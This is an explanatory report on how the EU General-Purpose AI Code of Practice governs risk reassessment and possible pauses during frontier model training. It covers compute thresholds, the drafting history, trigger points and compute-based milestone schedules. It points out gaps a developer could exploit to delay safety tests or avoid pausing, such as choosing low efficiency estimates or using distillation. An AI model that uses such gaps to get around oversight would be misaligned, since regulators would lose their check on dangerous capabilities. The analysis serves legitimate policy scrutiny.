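# Milestones for reassessing risk and pausing frontier AI training under the EU Code of Practice

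## The EU rules and the stages of a training run

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers only the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter promises to assess the risks of such a model repeatedly, including during training, and to continue only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company chooses most of the assessment points itself. Whether those points are well chosen depends partly on the law, which determines which models and risks the promise covers, and partly on engineering, because a model changes in different ways at different stages of training.

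### Systemic risk and the 10^25 line

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently and be built into other companies' products. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the Act, quoted on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's web page *Article 55*, sets out what makes a risk systemic. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.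 Expert help with a biological weapon could be a systemic risk if only the strongest models were able to give it. Inventing a train time is not one, because far weaker models make the same mistake. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and no test of a half-trained model measures either of those directly.

Nobody can determine systemic risk from a model's design, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the amended text, contains the rule. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.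 The count is cumulative, so a model crosses the threshold at a definite moment during its training.

Training compute, the total of these operations, is a crude measure of what a model can do, and the Commission admits as much. Its reasoning appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind companies but do set out the reading of the law on which the Commission bases its enforcement. There it calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and prefers it because a single number combines the size of the model with the amount of training data, and because companies can estimate that number fairly easily. (The passage concerns a lower line, 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose in the first place. The reasoning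 carries over.)

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, would remain selective. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its existing tools to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or explore measures other than compute. The Commission can change the figure, but the text still had 10^25 on 27 July 2026. The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer, since any replacement would probably cover its largest models too.

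The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission without delay once its model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will, and within two weeks at most. The second trigger matters more in practice, because a company reserves its chips and plans its data long before a large run begins, so it generally knows the total compute in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that this expectation appears in the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles). With its notification, the company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 does not require the company to pause training while the Commission reviews the submission.

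Article 55 gives the developer four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, so it is the legal basis for any check during training. But Article 55 sets no timetable for such checks and no rule on when to stop a run.

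It is somewhat unclear how far the Act applies to a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come to market. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cites recital 97, under which the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that plans to sell its model in the EU eventually would be unwise to rely on the exclusion for models not yet on the market.

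### The Code and its signatories

The Code is not law, but it gives the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies may rely on it until a harmonised European standard exists, which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts at August 2027 or later.

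Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the law, but not its legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the law, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time but remains bound by Article 55, which the Commission has had powers to enforce since 2 August 2026.

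In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, down from the 26 that Kroet (2025) counted at the start. The Commission's page does not explain the difference. Six of the 21 are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European names, and the other thirteen include Cohere, ServiceNow and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and has to satisfy the Act's rules on transparency and copyright in some other way. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories.

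Meta prominently refused to sign the code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the September list either. Most of the companies on it have little bearing on training pauses. The safety chapter is optional for a company that neither builds nor plans a model with systemic risk, and the list does not show which of the smaller firms accepted it. Only a minority of signatories will ever have a frontier run to interrupt if the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers is anywhere near right.

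### From pre-training to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. The first stage is **pre-training**. The model receives an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Developers continuously monitor the average error of these predictions, called the training loss. Pre-training lasts weeks or months. The model learns a good deal of chemistry and programming during this stage, although neither is an explicit training goal, because both help it predict text.

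Towards the end, developers usually change the training data. In these **later data phases**, which many of them call mid-training, they train the model on a mixture with more code, mathematics and carefully selected documents. They also make smaller adjustments to the model at each step and often increase the length of text it can process at once. These phases are comparatively short, but scores on particular tests can rise quickly during them.

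The pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches it to follow them by training it to imitate good answers to example requests. This takes little compute but can change test results a lot, because a model that doesn't respond to the question will fail a test even if it has learned most of the answers.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Developers use it to teach models to be polite and to refuse some requests, but also to train them on hard mathematics, software projects and long jobs in which the model operates a computer by itself. Training on these long jobs bears most directly on systemic risk. Developers now use far more compute on reinforcement learning than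 they did a few years ago.

**Internal use** often starts before training ends. Staff let the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor, sometimes giving it wider access to company systems than any customer will have. **Release**, which the Act calls "placing on the market", is the first time the developer makes the model available in the EU, whether through a chat product, an API or downloadable weights. Developers don't always follow the stages in order. They may go back from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning, or release one version while training the next from the same weights.

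Throughout the training run, the developer saves **checkpoints**, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. If a machine fails, the developer can restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. To make this possible, the developer also stores the internal state of the training algorithm. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so a safety team can load it on other machines and test it without stopping the main run.

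How much compute a run takes follows from a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as much compute, another 4 FLOP, which gives the factor of six. The rule is good enough for planning a pre-training run, but N should count only the parameters used for each token, which in many current models are a fraction of the total. The rule underestimates the compute for reinforcement learning, because the model also uses compute to generate its attempts.

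### A hypothetical run of 100 days

Suppose a developer uses 5×10^26 FLOP over 100 days at constant speed. By the rule above, this is enough to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. Each day adds 5×10^24 FLOP. If one chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible round figure, the run needs about 145,000 chips. Real runs are less even because hardware fails and engineers change settings along the way, but assuming constant speed simplifies the arithmetic.

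The run passes 10^25 FLOP at the end of day 2, when the model has completed 2% of its training and is presumably still poor at most things. A developer that planned the run would have notified the Commission before day 1. One that failed to foresee crossing the threshold would have to do so by day 16, when the run will have used 8×10^25 FLOP. The Article 51 threshold therefore establishes early that the rules apply, but provides no marker for the remaining 98 days.

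### Reassessing, pausing and withholding

Suppose on day 40 the developer wants to know whether the model has become dangerous. Discussions of what the developer might do then tend to treat three separate decisions as one.

The developer can *reassess* the model while training continues. The safety team tests the day-40 checkpoint for, say, five days, during which the run adds another 2.5×10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the amount that brought the model under the rules. By the time the results arrive, the tested checkpoint is five days out of date. Reassessing doesn't commit the developer to any further action, and the run will usually continue.

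It can *pause training*, which means halting all updates to the weights until a stated condition is met, such as adding a better safeguard, running a second round of tests, or getting an outside opinion. This is expensive because 145,000 chips stand idle or must be given other work at short notice, though a checkpoint allows the run to resume later. A pause prevents the model from becoming more capable but doesn't remove the capabilities it already has, so a thief or a careless employee could still do as much harm with the weights on the company's servers.

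The developer can instead *withhold release*. It continues the run to day 100, then keeps the model from customers or gives a few of them restricted access. It can truthfully announce that it has held back the model for safety reasons while it continues to train it. Withholding release guards against misuse by the public, which may be enough if the main danger is that anyone could ask the model for help with a crime. It does very little to reduce the danger of theft, or of what the model does while staff use it inside the company.

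## What the Code asks at a milestone, from first draft to final text

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Code's drafters published three drafts and a final text, loosening the rules on when a company must test a model in training but tightening the rule on what it may do after a bad result. Early on, they suggested a test each time training compute had grown by a certain multiple, but let each company write its own conditions for stopping. The final text contains no such interval, but it commits signatories to proceed with development only if they find the risk acceptable. Whether this requires a company to pause training depends largely on whether "proceed with the development" means "continue the training run".

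### Milestones in the first two drafts

Sub-Measure 11.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to collect evidence of risk "at regular milestones" during training. One example was every four-fold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The draft explicitly counted supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so a company could not declare training over after pre-training and skip the remaining tests.

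At each milestone, the company would update an unfinished report on the model's safety and security. It would have to base any decision about further development on this report and, before deciding, send the AI Office the same version its own managers used. These rules might have let the AI Office learn of a decision to continue a risky run before the company acted on it.

The rule on stopping was weaker. Under Measure 14, each company would have a Framework setting out how it assesses and limits systemic risk. In it, the company would describe when it would stop developing a model, withdraw it or even delete it, and what would allow it to resume. The drafters' examples of what would allow this were better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis, so a company that expected large enough benefits could have resumed work on a model without making it safer.

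Measure 6.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, moved the milestones to predetermined points "at which the model could potentially become significantly more capable". The example changed to a milestone at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, with wider gaps early in training and narrower ones later. Companies would have to assess the risk at each milestone and reduce it if necessary, whereas under the first draft they only had to collect evidence.

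The drafters also added a rule for the gaps between milestones. If earlier results suggested that a model was approaching a high tier of risk and might reach it before the next milestone, the company had to collect more evidence before crossing that milestone. Taken literally, the rule could have forced a company without that evidence to pause its run, but in practice this would rarely have happened. In the hypothetical 100-day run, compute doubles between day 40 and day 80, which leaves 40 days for tests that take five days.

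Measure 6.1 of the December draft also required a company to have its Framework ready before it started the final training run. By then, the company had to have designed and tried out its evaluations and told the evaluators when to expect the model. Measure 6.3 required an assessment before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. The drafters also ruled out cost-benefit arguments for resuming after a stop. A company could resume only after it had improved its safeguards and an assessment had then shown that the risk was below the unacceptable level.

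They proposed numerical targets for measuring compliance after release, such as re-running all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, but none for the training milestones.

### The dispute over the drafts

In December the drafters published replies to comments on the November draft. They explained that they had specified milestones because the earlier word, "continuous", was too general. Among other concessions, they dropped the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report the company used internally, and asked only for the reasoning behind a decision. Some respondents had argued that the rule was onerous and would harm internal decision-making, for example because legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all.

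The November draft called for companies to state when a decision needed input or authorisation from external actors such as the AI Office. Under the December draft, companies explicitly did not have to involve anyone, but they had to disclose whether they did. The final text is much the same, so the company still decides whether to continue a training run.

Germany's public lobby register holds two industry papers on the drafts, neither with a named author. Microsoft submitted the two-page paper on the December draft. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) lists it under registration number R002153 and shows that it was sent to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) gives that number to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The five-page paper on the March 2025 draft may well be Microsoft's too. It repeats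 several of the same complaints, some in similar words, and Microsoft amended its register entry on 8 April, four weeks after that draft came out. This evidence is circumstantial, and another company or an association could have written the paper.

Microsoft's paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, mainly complains that the draft would tie up safety staff in paperwork. It does not object to milestones as such. Microsoft wanted the drafters to delete the six-monthly reports on whether a company's Framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it, and to ask for updates only after a major shift in a model's risk. It also opposed a commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, arguing that this would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating them.

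The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, three fewer than in December, and that the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology changes. The opening statement of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes as refinements that left the Code's objectives intact.

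The unsigned reply, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is more relevant to training. It objected that nine overlapping commitments covered when and how to assess a model, and asked the drafters to merge several of them. It also asked them to delete Measure II.9.2, which would have required a company to send the AI Office detailed information within four weeks of first notifying it about a model. This information would have covered forecasts of the model's capabilities, potential systemic risks, plans for assessing and reducing them, and risks that might arise during development. In most cases, the deadline would have fallen before training was finished. The reply argued that such an early account would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading", since post-training and the evaluations after it show a model's risks much more clearly. It said it was enough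 for companies to promise to apply their Frameworks throughout development and to add safeguards if a significant risk appeared during pre-training.

They have a point about the tests, which a pretrained model may fail because it doesn't follow instructions. But Measure II.9.2 asked largely for forecasts and plans, which a company can write before it has a model to test. The difficulty of testing early is at least as good a reason to submit a forecast as to omit one, because a promise to react to test results offers little reassurance if tests during pre-training reveal so little.

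Twelve industry associations made a broader complaint, calling the March draft an encouraging but still insufficient step and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Civil society groups objected to how much influence companies had. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, covered in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, concluded that big technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on in the process". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended model-level duties by comparing models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying each vehicle that uses the same engine.

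Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that providers received another shortened version in June. Industry got some of what it had asked for. Under the final text, a company must give the AI Office a general Framework soon after notification, but a report on the particular model only before release. It must review the Framework every 12 months, rather than every six as in the December draft, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that the company is following it. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the simplification on the day of publication but still found the testing duties very extensive and vaguely worded.

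It is difficult to say whether the Code lost its compute interval because of lobbying. Neither paper in the German register argues against the interval or the rule about not proceeding with development. In their statement on the final chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but give no details. They had said in March that they wanted flexibility, which would be reason enough to drop a number that might soon be out of date.

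### From trigger point to decision in the final text

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) replaced milestones with "trigger points". Under Measure 1.1 a company describes these points in its Framework, explains how it will use them and justifies its choice. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release.

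In December the drafters had wanted the Framework ready before the final training run began. The later deadline makes little difference to a company that notifies the Commission months ahead, as expected under the Act. But if a company had no Framework and notified the Commission just before the hypothetical run began, it could set its trigger points as late as day 28, with 28% of the training done.

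Measure 1.2 requires the company to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at these points. They may be automated and need not meet the detailed evaluation standards in the Code's Appendix 3. The December draft had called for a full risk management process at every milestone, from identifying risks to judging and reducing them. A company can run quick tests far more often than full investigations, and frequent tests are more likely to catch a sudden improvement. But a quick test can miss an ability that appears only when skilled testers spend days drawing it out.

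The measure lists six possible bases for trigger points: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it answers) and affordances (roughly, the tools and access the model has). The list begins with "e.g.", so a company may choose some of these or use unlisted ones, such as training loss or test scores. The only general requirement is that the points be "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues give no interval, no minimum number and no advice to test more often later in training. They also left out the December rule about collecting more evidence when a model approaches a high tier.

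A company would struggle to justify setting a single trigger point at the end of pre-training, since Measure 1.2 requires it to assess risks "continuously" along the entire lifecycle. It could more easily defend setting four trigger points where an outside expert would prefer twelve, because the Code doesn't specify a number.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run sets a trigger point on day 40 and spends five days on automated tests of biological knowledge. On day 45, the results show that the model scored much higher than the developer forecast. Measure 1.2 requires the developer to take the results into account, either by broadening or deepening its assessment or by starting a full one. The measure doesn't specify which response is required for a given gap between forecast and result. It also requires the developer to adjust its safeguards in light of the results, for instance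 by restricting which employees can access the model.

The developer chooses a full assessment, which has four steps. It identifies the systemic risks from the model, then analyses each one. The analysis uses, at a minimum, state-of-the-art evaluations, open-ended testing and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be. The developer then judges whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and begins again. It may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment of the model that are still appropriate.

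If the investigation takes three weeks, the developer reaches its judgement on day 66. By then, the run has used 3.3×10^26 FLOP, 65% more than on day 40, when the developer saved the checkpoint it is judging. Measure 1.2 does not require the developer to halt training while it investigates.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define **systemic risk tiers** before it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least by what the model can do. For example, a tier might begin where the model can guide a biology student through most steps of making a dangerous virus. For each risk, the company needs at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, though for risks outside the Code's specified list it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The company's Framework describes the safeguards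 it would need at each tier, and with those in place it may conclude that the risk is still acceptable after the model reaches that tier.

The company must add a safety margin when it applies the tiers. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty for the margin to cover: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and people may get around the safeguards. The first is unavoidable during training. On day 66 the company has test results for an earlier version of the model, and 34 days of training remain. A result just below a tier would hardly justify concluding that the model will stay below it.

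Measure 4.2 then requires signatories to "only proceed with the development" of the model, its release and/or its use if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If they have not, or can reasonably foresee that they soon won't, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding. In particular, they must keep the model off the market, restrict its availability or recall it, as necessary. They must also add safety or security safeguards and carry out another round of assessment.

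The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model comes to market, but not at any particular point in training. It also requires one when certain conditions for updating the company's report on the model apply. The company doesn't have to produce that report until release, so these conditions are of little use during a first training run. The December draft required an assessment for internal deployment, but the final text doesn't require a full one for internal deployment by itself. At most, internal deployment may count as a trigger point under "user access".

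### Whether the Code requires a training pause

None of the three steps in Measure 4.2 is a training pause. One could infer that the drafters were thinking only about release, and that a company complies if it keeps a dangerous model from customers while continuing to train it.

The sentence before the list makes this hard to defend. It names development separately from placing the model on the market and from using it, and the word "development" would be redundant if a company could always comply by withholding release. The words "in particular" also show that a company may have to take steps beyond the three listed. Because the company must act "prior to proceeding", there must be some interval in which it does not proceed.

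The drafting history supports this reading. In both early drafts, companies were to set conditions under which "further development and deployment" would not go ahead. A company could have read the "and" to mean that it only had to avoid doing both, so holding back deployment was enough. The final text says "and/or", which makes that argument much harder. The drafters also turned a duty to describe conditions in a document into a direct commitment not to proceed. Under recital (i) of the final chapter, signatories are to interpret every measure, in case of doubt, in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks". A reading that lets a company go on strengthening a model it has judged too dangerous would fit poorly with that objective.

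The Code's own list of safeguards provides a better argument against a pause. Measure 5.1 includes changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning is training. If "not proceeding with the development" meant that no weight could change, the company could not use this safeguard. So the commitment cannot require a complete halt to weight updates in every case, but it can still require the company to stop the training that makes the model more capable while it works on the safeguards. For the hypothetical developer on day 66, that would mean halting the main run, even if a small team went on fine-tuning a copy.

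The developer might reply that it can make the risk acceptable without halting anything. It could keep the model inside the company, strengthen the protection of the weights and reassess the risk. It could then conclude that the risk is acceptable because nobody outside the company can access the model, and proceed. The text leaves room for this, because the measures it lists include keeping a model off the market and restricting access to it. The conclusion will sometimes be right, for instance when misuse by the public is the only serious danger.

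But the safety margin makes the manoeuvre harder. The developer must allow for what the model will be able to do after another 34 days of training, and for the chance that someone steals the weights or that staff misuse them. If it cannot convincingly address the risk of theft, it cannot reach the finding it needs, and Measure 4.2 bars it from continuing. It can then comply only by pausing.

It is unclear when a company must find the risks acceptable. Measure 4.2 bars it from developing a model unless it has done so. Read strictly, this would require a finding before training starts, based on forecasts and experience with earlier models. But Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment only before release. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to read them as allowing a company to train until it finds, or can reasonably foresee finding, that the risk is unacceptable. The company would then have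 considerable control over when it must stop, because it chooses the trigger points and decides which results warrant a full assessment.

The provision on foreseeing an unacceptable risk limits that control somewhat. On day 45 the hypothetical developer had a surprisingly good score on an automated test but no final judgement. If the score made it reasonably foreseeable that the full assessment would find the risk unacceptable, the duty to take measures before proceeding arose that day, three weeks before the assessment was complete. A cautious developer would halt the run that day, but a less cautious one would call the score inconclusive and keep training, and the Code contains no threshold that would prove it wrong.

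Either developer would eventually have to account for its choice. Measure 7.2 requires the report on the model to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins the company used, and a description of how it decided to proceed with both development and release. This is further evidence that the drafters saw continuing development as a separate decision. But the company only has to produce the report before it places the model on the market, which in the hypothetical run would be some time after day 100.

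## Milestones set by training compute

A compute milestone is a number of floating-point operations that a developer fixes before a training run begins. Once the running total reaches it, the safety team tests the latest checkpoint. The Code's early drafts suggested a milestone at every two- to four-fold increase, and the final text still lists training compute as a possible basis for trigger points. Compute milestones are the easiest kind to plan for and the easiest for outsiders to verify. But compute measures what a developer puts into a model, and some ways of making a model more capable add very little to the total.

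### Counting the operations

The training program logs every token it processes, so a developer that knows how many parameters the model uses for each token can estimate training compute at any point in pre-training. The rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens processed so far. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines calls this the architecture-based approach. In one of its examples, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

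The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as before), L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that speed the chips reach on average. In the hypothetical run, 145,000 chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The annex gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, as 9.89×10^14 operations per second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed on average, the run uses about 5×10^26 FLOP.

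Utilisation is the least certain factor in this formula, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Using 50% instead of 40% would raise the estimate from the same machine records to 6.2×10^26 FLOP. A developer can measure its utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess.

The Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. This tolerance is harmless for the 10^25 threshold, because the hypothetical model uses fifty times that much compute, but it is less suitable for milestones. If the developer estimates 3.2×10^26 FLOP, which the run should reach on day 64, a 30% error either way means the true figure could be the amount expected on any day from 45 to 83. The developer can largely avoid this problem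 by using one method throughout, because a constant percentage error leaves the ratios between milestones unchanged. It should also write the method into its Framework, so that nobody can switch methods partway through to postpone a test.

Every operation counts equally toward a compute milestone, whatever its numerical precision. Modern chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that lowers the precision partway through training may reach its next milestone several days earlier than planned.

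### What the Commission includes

Under the annex's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pre-training, fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training) that isn't public. Discarded data count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have found the 10 without generating the rest. A developer that builds a model by merging the weights of several others adds up the compute used to make each one.

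The annex doesn't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule seems to cover them because the model generates them privately for its own training. For a developer that trains heavily on long computer tasks, these attempts may be the largest part of the compute after pre-training.

Developers may leave out compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments. They may also leave out evaluations and red-teaming, so testing at one milestone doesn't bring the next one closer. The hardware method will overcount training compute if the developer forgets to subtract excluded work that runs on the training cluster, such as monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the additional compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

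The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs if it keeps them private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the hypothetical model, with its 2 trillion active parameters, generates 1 trillion tokens of training text, this takes 4×10^24 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 6×10^23. The student's total is 4.6×10^24, less than half the threshold for systemic risk, although its teacher took a hundred times as much compute to train. The law would not presume that the student has high-impact capabilities, and a schedule of milestones starting at 10^25 would never require testing it.

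### Effective compute

Raw FLOP are a poor basis for comparing models from different years because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The Code's early drafts and several company policies therefore used **effective compute**, which multiplies raw compute by an efficiency factor. If a new training recipe achieves the same result as last year's with a third of the compute, its factor is 3, and 10^26 FLOP of training with the new recipe equals 3×10^26 FLOP with the old one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of the company's voluntary safety framework, uses the same arithmetic in a footnote. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, which gives a nine-fold "effective scaleup".

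To measure the efficiency factor, a developer trains one series of small models with the old recipe and a second series with the new one. It plots each model's error against its training compute and draws a curve through each series. Then it picks an error level and reads off how much compute each recipe needs to reach it. The efficiency factor is the ratio of those two amounts.

This works well if the two curves fall at the same rate. If the new recipe's curve is steeper, the factor depends on the amount of compute at which the developer measures it. Suppose the old recipe's error falls in proportion to C^-0.050 and the new one's to C^-0.055, and the two are equal at 10^18 FLOP. The new recipe is then twice as efficient at 10^21 FLOP and more than six times as efficient at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that measured the factor at 10^21 FLOP, where experiments are cheap, would underestimate the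 effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run by a factor of about three.

Researchers outside the companies have used published results to estimate the gains. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted curves to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

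Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) questioned what such a number means. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the same period. From these experiments and the literature, they explained an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, whereas earlier work implied 22,000-fold. When they included gains that grow with scale, their estimate rose to 6,930-fold, mostly from replacing older recurrent networks with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of about three for the largest models, and by more than two hundred if the small experiments are taken at face value. Their evidence also casts doubt on whether a single annual rate exists. A rate that depends mostly on one change of architecture years ago is a weak guide to how much a developer's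 training methods improved last year.

How much this matters depends on where the developer starts counting. Within a run that keeps the same recipe, the efficiency factor is constant and cancels out, so effective compute doubles on the same days as raw compute. The estimate matters when the developer counts from its last tested model. Suppose that model used 10^26 FLOP, finished training a year earlier and passed a full assessment, and the developer promises to test again after a four-fold increase in effective compute. The new run reaches that point on day 28 with the central estimate of 2.8, and on day 15 or day 44 with the ends of the confidence interval. A developer that preferred to test late could use the low estimate and cite a respectable paper to support it.

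A developer can reduce this freedom by measuring its own recipe at several scales and recording the factor before the run starts. It would still have to decide what to do when the recipe changes during training, for instance when it switches to a richer data mixture for the final weeks. The model then improves faster while raw compute grows at the usual pace, and a factor measured in advance won't account for the difference.

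### Placing milestones in the 100-day run

In the hypothetical run, a developer that first tests at 10^25 FLOP and then at every doubling of compute reaches milestones on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If it tests at every four-fold increase instead, the milestones fall on days 2, 8 and 32. Both schedules concentrate the tests early in the run, leaving none for the last 36 days with doublings and the last 68 days with four-fold increases.

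The December 2024 draft called for the opposite, with wide gaps early and narrow ones late, but the step sizes it suggested could not produce that pattern. If the developer uses four-fold steps at first and two-fold steps afterwards, it tests on days 2, 8, 32 and 64, and the next test would fall on day 128, four weeks after the run has ended. Another test between day 64 and the end would require a step smaller than 1.56, which is below the suggested range.

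The length of the final gap is also partly due to chance. A 130-day run at the same speed would reach the day-128 milestone and have only two days left. With six-fold steps, the 100-day run has tests on days 2, 12 and 72, so its final gap is shorter than with doubling, even though the milestones are further apart overall.

A reasonable argument for leaving the schedule as it is starts from how a language model's error tends to fall by a similar proportion each time compute doubles. If capabilities follow, each doubling brings a similar improvement. Compute grows by a factor of only 1.56 in the last 36 days, from day 64 to day 100. That is less than in any earlier interval, so the model would also improve less.

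This argument is only half convincing, because it treats all improvements alike. Safety depends on whether the model crosses a dangerous level, which it can do only once it is better than the models that have already passed their tests. By the estimates above, the new model matches its predecessor's effective compute between day 4 and day 11. It probably matches its predecessor's capabilities later than that, since a very large model early in its run is usually weaker than a smaller one that has completed its training with the same compute. The tests on days 2 and 4 therefore mainly check that the tests themselves work, because the model is almost certainly still less capable than one the company already sells.

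A developer could instead test each time the remaining training compute halves, or at equal intervals of compute. The table compares the schedules.

| Schedule | Test days | Longest stretch without a test | Growth in compute after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from 10^25 FLOP | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 36 days, at the end | 1.56-fold |
| Four-fold steps from 10^25 FLOP | 2, 8, 32 | 68 days, at the end | 3.1-fold |
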